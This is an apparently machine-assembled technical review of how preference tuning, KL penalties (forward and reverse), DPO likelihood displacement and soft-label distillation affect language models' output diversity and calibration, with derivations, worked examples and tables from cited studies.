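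Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO concentrated on one region, even with an entropy bonus. A version that divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared covered all four. This supports the proposed cause because the correction directly targets it. In four dimensions, the difference between the two methods was much smaller.

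This feedback has less effect when the objective includes a KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* shows that such an objective is strictly concave and has a single optimum, so an early lead can change the path of training but not the optimum, although real training may stop well before reaching it. The feedback should matter most in recipes that use a very small β or omit the penalty, as many recipes for reasoning models now do. It is also unclear how closely a large language model follows the equation, because its answers share parameters, so an update to one answer changes others.

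### Where DPO moves probability

DPO skips the sampling loop, but it can shift probability to responses that nobody compared. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement."

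The demonstration used about the simplest possible setting. Each model had to indicate with a single token whether it agreed with a statement. Each model first went through a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO training on one prompt and one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
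|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer, which is harmless. In the other three rows, some of the probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

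The cause lies in how a model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and the token's logit depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a simplified one-dimensional example, Never is at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Preferring No to Never gives a direction of −1 − (−2) = +1. A unit step in that direction changes the logits by −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. This raises No relative to Never, as the loss requires, but it raises Yes more.

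Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in longer responses, with more displacement when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly. When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Displacement reduces diversity when the lost probability concentrates on a few responses rather than spreading over many. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" that concentrates it. With a softmax, a training step that lowers a rejected token's probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. After one large step (step size 1), the probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The top token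 gains 8 percentage points, although the rejected token had only 1 to lose, because the two tokens in between also lose probability.

When the two responses are single tokens at the same position, the upward push on the preferred token cancels this squeezing effect. Squeezing therefore matters in longer responses, where the downward push acts alone once the two texts diverge. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, squeezing is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, which is increasingly the case as DPO proceeds. At the same learning rate, the model's confidence in most responses fell much faster under DPO than under SFT. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a gentler penalty on rejected responses, describes the effect as lowering the probability of every response except the most confident one.

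This could plausibly explain the narrowing in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment. Making badly formatted answers less likely could have made the most common names and cities more likely, even though the preferences didn't favour them. Neither study tested that directly.

### Whether reverse KL is to blame

A common explanation of mode collapse is that the KL penalty uses reverse KL, which is "mode-seeking," and that a forward, "mass-covering" penalty would preserve more diversity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also calls reverse KL "mode-seeking."

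GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from cases where the fitted distribution is too simple to match the target. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match the target exactly, which brings both divergences to zero. Language models are highly flexible, so they expect them to behave more like the flexible distribution than the single bell curve.

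The derivation at the start of this section leads to the same conclusion. Maximizing the usual objective minimizes the reverse KL divergence to π*, and the solution is π* itself, however many peaks it has. If π* has one dominant peak, a model that collapses onto it has optimized the objective correctly. The number of peaks depends on the rewards, the reference model and β.

GX-Chen and colleagues then work out what happens with a forward KL penalty, D(π_ref‖π). Only the part of the penalty that depends on π matters, so the objective is to maximize

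Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y)

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, so r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) must have the same value, Λ, for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward, the denominator for the best answer approaches zero, and that answer takes nearly all the probability. A forward KL penalty can therefore also lead to collapse.

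However, the two penalties concentrate probability at different rates. The table shows A's optimal share of probability in the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer A and the reference is evenly split.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |

At β = 0.1, B keeps 11% under the forward penalty and less than 2% under the reverse one. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how models come to rely on one problem-solving strategy, shows why. With a forward penalty, the combined share of all answers other than the best is at most

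β(1 − π_ref(best)) / Δ

where Δ is the reward gap between the best answer and the runner-up. In the example, the bound is 12% at β = 0.1 and 1.2% at β = 0.01. The minority's share therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to β, whereas under a reverse penalty it shrinks exponentially in 1/β. Both reach near-certainty if β is small enough, which is the point that GX-Chen and colleagues stress, but the choice of direction makes a considerable difference at the values of β that developers use.

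Training with a forward KL penalty also does not automatically cover every peak, although forward KL is known for doing so. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with the penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Following that gradient would require sampling from π* and training on the samples, as in SFT. Methods that generate many responses and fine-tune on the best ones approximate this.

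Xiao and colleagues reach a related result for f-divergences, a broad family that includes both directions of KL. Changing the divergence changes how strongly rewards affect an answer's probability, but the reference probability is still a multiplying factor, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives remains at a disadvantage.

There is some experimental evidence that the forward KL penalty preserves entropy, but not that it improves accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL worked better for mathematics. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful for the task. This explanation fits the table, but it is an interpretation of results from one small model, and a mathematics score does not measure diversity.

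The "mode-seeking" label may still describe part of what happens before training reaches its optimum. Reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from the model's own samples, so it gets no direct signal about a good answer that the model never produces. This limit comes from sampling, so changing the direction of the penalty would not remove it.

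## What a low-entropy reference does to KL-regularized fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a preference-tuned model further, for example to teach it a new task or adapt it to different users. If they add a KL penalty, the reference is usually the model they start from, whose output distribution may be much narrower than the base model's. The optimal distribution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight, then normalizes. An answer that the earlier tuning made less likely therefore needs a higher reward to reach the same probability.

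### Three answers and two references

Suppose a prompt has three acceptable answers, A, B and C. The base model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the tuned model gives them 97%, 2% and 1%. The base model's entropy is 1.03 nats and the tuned model's is 0.15. Except where an experiment is mentioned, the comparisons below are derived from the formula for the optimum, so they describe a model that has reached that optimum.

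If a new reward rates all three answers equally, exp(r/β) is the same for each and cancels out. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then keeps the reference odds at every β. A stays 2.5 times as likely as C with the base reference and 97 times as likely with the tuned one. Lowering β, the usual way to let a model move away from its reference, has no effect here, and neither does switching to a forward KL penalty. Equal rewards are common because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually gives every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0.

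GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Across values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, most runs learned the task, but all except one ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. As the formula predicts, equal rewards did not even out the answers, but the collapse was more severe than predicted. At the optimum, the model would have kept its starting odds, and no run would have settled on 2. Answers that get ahead early gain probability faster, as the previous section explained, which could explain why runs dropped one number and why some settled on 2.

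Suppose the new reward is higher for C than for A. For C to become as likely as A, the reward gap must equal β times the logarithm of the reference odds of A to C. The required gap is β ln 2.5, or 0.92β, with the base reference and β ln 97, or 4.6β, with the tuned one. At β = 0.1, the gaps are 0.09 and 0.46. If the rewards come from an accurate Bradley–Terry model, 52% of raters would have to prefer C to A with the base reference and 61% with the tuned one.

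A small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues agrees with this relation. Two outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the better one was 1.9 nats less likely under the reference. The formula predicts that the optimum switches to the better output when β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The table shows the optimum when β is 0.1 and the new reward favours C over both other answers by 0.3.

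| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.03 nats |
| Optimum with base reference | 10% | 6% | 83% | 0.56 nats |
| Tuned reference | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| Optimum with tuned reference | 81% | 2% | 17% | 0.54 nats |

The same reward makes C the usual answer with the base reference but leaves it a minority answer with the tuned one. The two optima have almost the same entropy, so a diversity score would hardly distinguish them. In this example, the narrow reference mainly affects which answer is most common. Fine-tuning also makes the tuned model's answers more varied, because the new reward favours a different answer from the one the model usually gave.

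A developer could compensate by lowering β. With the tuned reference, C reaches 83% at a β of about 0.048, roughly half the original value. But a lower β also weakens the penalty on other departures from the reference, including text that scores well because of errors in the reward model.

The direction of the KL penalty also makes a large difference. With a forward penalty and the same β and reward, C would reach 75% with the base reference and 67% with the tuned one. A forward penalty weights each answer by its reference probability, so with the tuned reference it mostly penalizes taking probability away from A, and the penalty stays small until A is nearly gone. The tuned reference therefore limits C much less, although with equal rewards A would still be 97 times as likely as C.

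### Old preferences in the new objective

A clear preference for C has so little effect because the tuned reference contains the results of an earlier round of training, and the penalty discourages the model from moving away from them. A short derivation from the general optimum gives the exact size of this effect.

Let π_b be the base model, and suppose the tuned model π_t is the optimum for an earlier reward r₀ with coefficient β₀. Then

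log π_t(y) = log π_b(y) + r₀(y)/β₀ − log Z₀

where Z₀ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

D(π‖π_t) = D(π‖π_b) − E[r₀]/β₀ + log Z₀

where E is the average over responses from π, the model in training. The new objective therefore becomes

E[r] − β D(π‖π_t) = E[r + (β/β₀) r₀] − β D(π‖π_b) − β log Z₀

The last term is a constant, so fine-tuning with a penalty towards the tuned model is equivalent to fine-tuning with a penalty towards the base model and a bonus of (β/β₀)r₀. The new training rewards the old preferences a second time, even if the developers never use the old reward model again.

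In the three-answer example, the change from 50/30/20 to 97/2/1 implies that the old reward favoured A over C by 3.66β₀, or 0.37 if β₀ was 0.1. The new reward favours C by 0.30, so the combined reward still favours A by 0.07, and the base model also favoured A. These reward differences correspond to 59% of raters preferring A in the old data and 57% preferring C in the new data.

Setting a high β to keep the second round of tuning gentle can make this worse. If developers tuned the first model at β₀ = 0.1 and then used β = 1, the old reward counts ten times as much as the new one. Lowering β gives the new reward more relative weight but does not remove the old one, which adds r₀/β₀ to an answer's log-probability before normalization, whatever the value of β. Changing β therefore cannot help when the new reward does not distinguish between answers.

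The effect also accumulates over repeated rounds. If developers train to the optimum, make the result the new reference and repeat with the same reward and β, the optimum after n rounds is the same as after a single round at β/n. With β = 0.1 and a 55% majority preferring A, a model that starts evenly split gives A 88% probability after one round, 98% after two and 99.8% after three. Some training recipes reset the reference like this. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training code computes the KL penalty, mentions regular resets as a way to recover performance lost to the penalty. These resets would also remove the protection that the original reference gave to less likely answers.

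Real tuned models rarely sit exactly at an optimum, but a version of the result holds without that assumption. For any tuned model and any base model that gives every answer some probability,

−β D(π‖π_t) = −β D(π‖π_b) + β E[log π_t(y) − log π_b(y)]

The bonus is now β times the change in log-probability that tuning caused, whatever the reason. That change can reflect raters' real preferences, but also the narrow style of a supervised fine-tuning dataset or an accident of DPO. For example, if developers used the model from Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment as a reference, the penalty would favour the names that DPO had made more common.

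### When the penalty stops protecting variety

The KL penalty rewards both entropy and answers that are already likely under the reference, as the identity in the opening section shows. Its effect on output diversity depends on which of these two rewards is stronger.

To compare them, move a very small amount of probability from A to C. Per unit moved, the penalty term in the objective changes by

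β { log [π(A)/π(C)] − log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(C)] }

The first logarithm comes from the entropy and the second from the reference. Moving probability from A to C therefore lowers the penalty only while the model being trained favours A over C more strongly than the reference does. This requires odds of A over C above 2.5 to 1 with the base reference and above 97 to 1 with the tuned reference.

Suppose the model in training currently gives the three answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, so that A is 18 times as likely as C. With the base reference, the penalty pushes probability from A towards C with a strength of 1.97β, while with the tuned reference it pushes from C towards A with a strength of 1.68β. The penalty therefore protects variety under the base reference and reduces it under the tuned one, even though the model and its entropy are the same in both cases.

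The KL penalty is also smaller for losing variety than for restoring it, as in the opening section's four-answer example. Moving from the base distribution to the tuned one incurs a penalty of 0.56β when the base model is the reference, and moving back incurs 1.08β when the tuned model is the reference.

### Narrow references and unstable training

A narrow reference can also disrupt training before it nears an optimum, though the clearest evidence comes from simulated robots. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied policies that sample continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, from a Gaussian distribution. The reference was a policy trained to imitate expert demonstrations, much as SFT trains a language model to imitate example responses.

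For a single action, the KL divergence from a trained policy with mean μ and variance σ² to a reference with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² is

D = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

The reference's variance is in the penalty's denominator, so the penalty grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The gradient of the reference's log-density at an action a is −(a − μ₀)/σ₀², which grows in the same way. The table shows this for a trained policy with a variance of 0.01 and a mean 0.1 from the reference's.

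| Reference variance | KL divergence | Size of the gradient at μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 1.15 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 8.35 | 100 |

Rudner and colleagues tested the same three variances on simulated walking and running tasks. They fixed the reference's mean at actions that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. With smaller variances, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and the policies earned less reward. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow. These results agree with the derivation, and because the mean was fixed, they are hard to attribute to anything but the smaller variance.

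Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem. In a task where a simulated hand had to open a door, Rudner and colleagues gave every reference the same mean, which solved the task about 80% of the time, but varied how they estimated the variance. With standard neural-network methods and a minimum of about 0.01, the fine-tuned policy succeeded at most 20% of the time. With a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The neural networks estimated the lowest variance in situations that the demonstrations did not cover, so the penalty held the new policy close to bad actions there. Adding an entropy bonus when training the reference did not prevent this.

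Only part of this carries over to language models. Tokens have no distance between them, so their KL divergence has no variance to divide by. It contains the logarithm of the reference probability, which changes slowly. If a model always answers C, its divergence from the tuned reference is 4.6 nats. If the reference gave C only one chance in a million, the divergence would still be only 13.8 nats. Apart from rounding, a softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the penalty stays finite. It can still become large over a long response, because the divergences of the tokens add up.

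The result about misplaced confidence may be more relevant. A tuned model can assign 97% probability to an answer on a prompt unlike anything in its training data, and the KL penalty treats that probability the same as a well-founded one. But applying the result to language models is an analogy, since Rudner and colleagues tested only control tasks.

Language-model training has another source of instability, because the code has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Shah and colleagues compare two common estimators. If ρ is the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained model's, then

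K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Both estimators have the right average, but K3 can vary widely between samples. Suppose the trained model now gives C 99.8% and A and B 0.1% each. Its true divergence from the tuned reference is 4.6 nats. K3 is 3.6 whenever the sample is C, but 962 on the one sample in a thousand that is A. This spike occurs mainly because the trained model gives very little probability to an answer that is likely under the reference. The reference's low entropy is not the main cause, since K3 for A would still be 493 with the base reference.

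Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1, and found that stability depended on where the code used the KL estimate. Subtracting K3 from the reward made performance collapse partially or completely at every β. Putting K1 directly into the loss made several runs unstable. K1's gradient there averages zero, so it adds noise without any penalty. The reference's probabilities do not appear in that gradient, so a narrow reference cannot have caused the instability through the penalty.

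The two remaining options were stable. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient for the objective in this section, and produced the more accurate models. Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO does, instead gives the gradient of a forward KL divergence at each token. If A, B and C were single tokens, C's optimal share with the tuned reference would therefore be 67% under GRPO's version and 17% under the standard objective. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B kept more entropy with K3 in the loss, which is consistent with this difference, but they did not vary the reference.

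Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty towards a tuned model can make training more stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on responses from slightly outdated copies of itself, as large training runs often do, with the original model as the reference and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and both stable versions of the penalty prevented this. So a tuned reference does not always cause the trouble that Rudner and colleagues saw. A direct test would train the same language model with references that differ only in entropy.

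### Raising β in practice

According to the derivations, a larger β should keep a model closer to its reference, and so increase its output diversity if the reference is more diverse than the model. In the previous section's example of a 60% majority, the minority answer's predicted share rises from less than 0.01% at β = 0.01 to 40% at β = 1.

Kirk and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the KL coefficient in their summarization experiment, testing 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 (reported in an appendix). Larger coefficients led to lower per-input diversity and generally to worse summaries, judging by how often GPT-4 preferred them to reference summaries, so raising the penalty did not trade quality for diversity.

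A narrow reference cannot explain this result, because the reference was the SFT model, which was more varied than the RLHF model it was meant to restrain. Kirk and colleagues leave the cause open. The formula describes the optimum, which their 750 training steps may not have reached. Their standard settings also paired a learning rate chosen by validation with a coefficient of 0.05, and that rate may not suit a penalty twenty times as strong. Their error bars show how much diversity varied between posts, not between repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the trend is. The trend also comes from one model size and one task.

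Other experiments do not settle whether a stronger KL penalty preserves variety. Dierking and colleagues found that models became less steerable when the penalty was weaker, which fits the derivations, but steerability is not the same as variety. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, nearly every run collapsed across a 30-fold range of β. A developer who raises β to protect variety should therefore measure the variety of the trained model's outputs, because training may not produce what the formula predicts.

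### What a base reference also protects

So far, A, B and C have all been acceptable answers. A base model also assigns probability to incoherent text, wrong answers and continuations that ignore the request, and a KL penalty towards the base model helps preserve their probability too.

Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly 56% of the time and the tuned model 93% of the time, as the Olmo 3 base and Think models did on GSM8K. Developers then fine-tune for something unrelated, such as a friendlier tone. If the new reward ignores correctness, the odds of a correct answer do not change at any β, so the optimum would be wrong 44% of the time with the base reference and 7% of the time with the tuned one. The same result kept A 97 times as likely as C, but here it makes the tuned model the better reference. To reach 93% from the base reference, the new reward would have to be 2.35β higher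 for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

Long responses make this problem bigger. If a base model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, it has only a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without a lapse. A fine-tuned model that never lapses must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.13), or about 2 nats, from that reference. At β = 0.1, staying on track therefore incurs a penalty of about 0.2 units of reward. For a tuned reference with a 0.01% chance of a lapse at each token, the penalty is 0.002. With a base reference, some of the KL divergence that appears to be available for variety is needed for basic competence.

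The bonus inherited from the old reward r₀ may reflect an arbitrary preference for A over C, but it also reflects whatever the model learned in earlier tuning about following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Using the base model as the reference removes all of r₀ from the objective, so the new reward has to supply the useful parts again. A reward model that covers only one narrow task is unlikely to do that.

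The choice of reference also depends on what the penalty is for. Shah and colleagues trace the penalty's use in sequence models to a 2017 method meant to preserve what a model had learned from its pretraining data. A base reference suits that purpose directly, whereas a tuned reference preserves only what earlier tuning left of that knowledge. Developers now use the penalty to limit language drift, over-optimization of the reward and forgetting, according to Shah and colleagues. If the concern is that a model will become less useful as an assistant, the tuned model is the natural reference.

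A rare answer remains possible with a tuned reference, because the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference does. With a large enough reward, C can therefore recover from 1%, or even from one in a million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* adds a separate entropy bonus that the standard RLHF objective lacks.

But a nonzero probability at the optimum helps little if training never samples the answer. With eight samples per prompt, a model that assigns C a probability of 20% produces it at least once for 83% of prompts, while a model that assigns it 1% does so for only 8%. These rates depend on the model that training starts from. If developers started from the tuned model and used the base model only as the reference, the optimum would give C 83%, but the first batches would still rarely contain it.

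## What a low-entropy teacher does to soft-label training

In soft-label training, also known as knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's distribution. Developers use this method to train small models from large ones. The teacher's distribution is the training target itself. A KL penalty, by contrast, only pulls a model towards its reference, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

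For each input, the teacher gives every possible output i a probability q_i, and the student computes logits z_i and turns them into probabilities p_i. The student minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −Σ q_i log p_i = H(q) + D(q‖p)

The teacher's entropy H(q) does not depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when the student's distribution equals the teacher's. The gradient on each logit is

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − q_i

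Training raises an answer's logit when the student's probability for that answer is below the teacher's, and lowers the logit when the student's probability is above the teacher's. A hard label is the special case where one answer has a probability of 1 and the others have 0.

In the previous section's example, the base model gave the three acceptable answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the tuned model gave them 97%, 2% and 1%. Suppose a student starts with equal probabilities for all three. The table shows how far one training step of size 1 moves each of the student's logits.

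| Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model as teacher | +0.17 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Tuned model as teacher | +0.64 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| Hard label A | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The tuned teacher's label has almost the same effect as the hard label. With the base teacher, the updates for B and C differ by 0.10, so the student learns that B is the better runner-up. With the tuned teacher they differ by 0.01, and with the hard label they do not differ.

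The meaning of the lost probability depends on the task. In next-token prediction, a spread over several tokens may mean that several continuations are good. If the teacher is instead labeling an answer as correct or incorrect, a spread means uncertainty, which can be checked against the facts.

### Next-token distributions

Suppose A, B and C are three good ways to continue a story. A student that copies the tuned teacher will choose A 97% of the time, and the effect compounds over a long text. Over ten such independent choices, the base teacher's distribution has 10.3 nats of entropy, as much as an even choice among 30,000 stories. The tuned teacher's distribution has 1.5 nats, as much as an even choice among about five.

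*Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) tests how a teacher's entropy affects a student's coverage. Cha and Cho treated a 1.7-billion-parameter language model as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on 10 million texts sampled from it. They sampled texts from the teacher at four temperatures and trained a separate 135-million-parameter student on each set. Precision is the average log-probability of the student's texts under the original model, and recall is the average log-probability of the original model's texts under the student. For both, values closer to zero are better.

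| Teacher's sampling temperature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

A lower-entropy teacher gave the student higher precision and lower recall. The gain looks much larger than the loss, but precision here measures how probable the student's text is under the original model, not how good it is. A model that repeated one very common phrase would also score well. The experiment lowered the teacher's entropy through sampling temperature and covered only pretraining, so it did not test a preference-tuned teacher. Cha and Cho expect the same trade-off in later training stages but leave testing this to future work.

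Training on only the teacher's most likely token is the extreme case of a low-entropy target. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained this way were more confident than their teachers at nearly every level of teacher confidence, except for some students of the largest teachers. When students were trained on the teacher's full distribution, the confident ones matched the teacher's confidence.

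### Probabilities on a judgment

A teacher can also label answers as correct or incorrect, or say which of two responses is better. Suppose that answer A is correct in 70% of cases like the one at hand. A student that copies a label of 0.70 has an expected log loss of

−0.70 ln 0.70 − 0.30 ln 0.30 = 0.61 nats

If the teacher says 0.98 instead, a student that copies it has an expected loss of

−0.70 ln 0.98 − 0.30 ln 0.02 = 1.19 nats

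This is worse than the 0.69 nats of a student that always assigns A a probability of 50%. Almost all the loss comes from the 30% of cases where A is wrong. Accuracy does not change, because both students choose A and are right 70% of the time. The difference matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide which answers a person should check.

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, which is 3.89 for 0.98 and 0.85 for 0.70. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature of about 4.6 turns 0.98 into 0.70 and corrects this label. But the same temperature applies to every item, including those where the teacher's high confidence was justified. The table gives the expected log loss, in nats, for three items that the teacher labels 0.98.

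| True probability of A | Student says 0.98 | Student says 0.70 | Student says 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 2.74 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

A temperature of 4.6 moves every item from the second column to the third. It fixes the first item but makes the second worse. On the third item, the teacher gives the wrong answer a higher probability, and no positive temperature can change which answer ranks first. A very high temperature can only bring the label close to 0.50.

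Temperature also cannot separate items that the teacher labels the same. If half of the items labelled 0.98 have a true probability of 0.70 and half have 0.98, the best single label is 0.84, which requires a temperature of about 2.3. The labels are then calibrated, since A is correct in 84% of cases labelled 0.84. But the expected loss is 0.44 nats, compared with 0.35 for a teacher that labels each item with its true probability.

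### Calibration before and after preference tuning

A model is calibrated if its answers are correct as often as its probabilities imply. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If every label puts 0.98 on one answer and that answer is correct 70% of the time, the ECE is 0.28.

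Two early reports found that tuning increases this error. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an RLHF model that looked very poorly calibrated, though a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

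More recent work finds the same pattern in open models and separates the effect of training from that of the chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. In one test, they read the probabilities the model gave to the four options. In another, they proposed each option in turn and read the probability of "true", which is the kind of number a soft-labelled judgment would use. The table shows the average ECE over the six pairs.

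| | Choosing among four options | Judging one answer true or false |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tuned model without chat template | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Tuned model with chat template | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Calibration got worse in every pair and on both tests, even though the tuned models chose the right option more often. Most of the decline remained without the template, so training was the main cause. The size of the effect varied widely. On true-or-false judgments, calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.02 to 0.65 for Gemma 3 4B. Only a quarter of the proposed answers were correct, so an error of 0.65 suggests that the Gemma model called nearly every answer true.

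The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when the user supplied it, giving "true" a probability 16 percentage points higher on average. This is a little surprising, because *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a tendency to agree with users among the ways RLHF distorts confidence, and that tendency would have the opposite effect. It is therefore better to collect soft labels with the answer in the user's message, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found reduced the ECE of these judgments by 0.10 on average.

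Their comparison treats all post-training as one step. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, instead tested the 8B version of Tulu 3 at each training stage, starting with the Llama 3.1 base model, on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Stage | First-token entropy (nats) | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong |
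|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| After SFT | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| After DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% |

Entropy fell at every stage, and confident answers, both right and wrong, became more common. The proportion of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 13%, with increases at SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. This rise is more informative than the final level, because a three-token answer can reach the confidence threshold with a total probability of 86%, so a 13% error rate could still be compatible with good calibration.

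The paper's larger claim, that tuning multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35, is less reliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent. They list 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same Llama base model on the same questions. Tuning also lowers the Llama model's accuracy in one table and raises it in another.

Huang and colleagues also drew several answers to each question and used the disagreement among them to predict which answers were wrong. The AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer shows more disagreement than a right one, was 0.78 for base models and 0.51, barely better than guessing, for tuned models. If this result holds, tuning removed much of the information about which answers were doubtful, and rescaling confidence with temperature would not bring it back.

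*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference collapse carries over to four-option multiple-choice questions, so that a model trained to strongly favour one response over another also favours one option too strongly. The preference-tuned models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 14% and 20%, and further fine-tuning, partly on questions from the subject being tested, reduced it to between 2% and 7%. The miscalibration can therefore be repaired, at least on subjects covered in the fine-tuning. But because the fine-tuning also taught the models new facts, the improvement does not show that preference collapse caused the miscalibration.

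### Overconfident and smoothed teachers

Distillation researchers had already encountered overconfident teachers, mostly in image classification, where ordinary training on hard labels is enough to produce them. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) attributes this overconfidence to cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero against a hard label, so training keeps raising the highest logit. To correct it, the paper applies a temperature to the teacher's outputs before the student trains on them. A temperature of 4 turns the 97/2/1 label into 59/22/19, much closer to the base model's 50/30/20.

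This works because the tuned teacher in the example still ranks B above C. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026), however, argues that labels from an overconfident teacher can remain too sharp after temperature scaling, so the student learns little about how the other classes relate and copies the teacher's confident mistakes. The two papers need not conflict, since temperature scaling can make small probabilities useful if they carry information, but not if they are noise.

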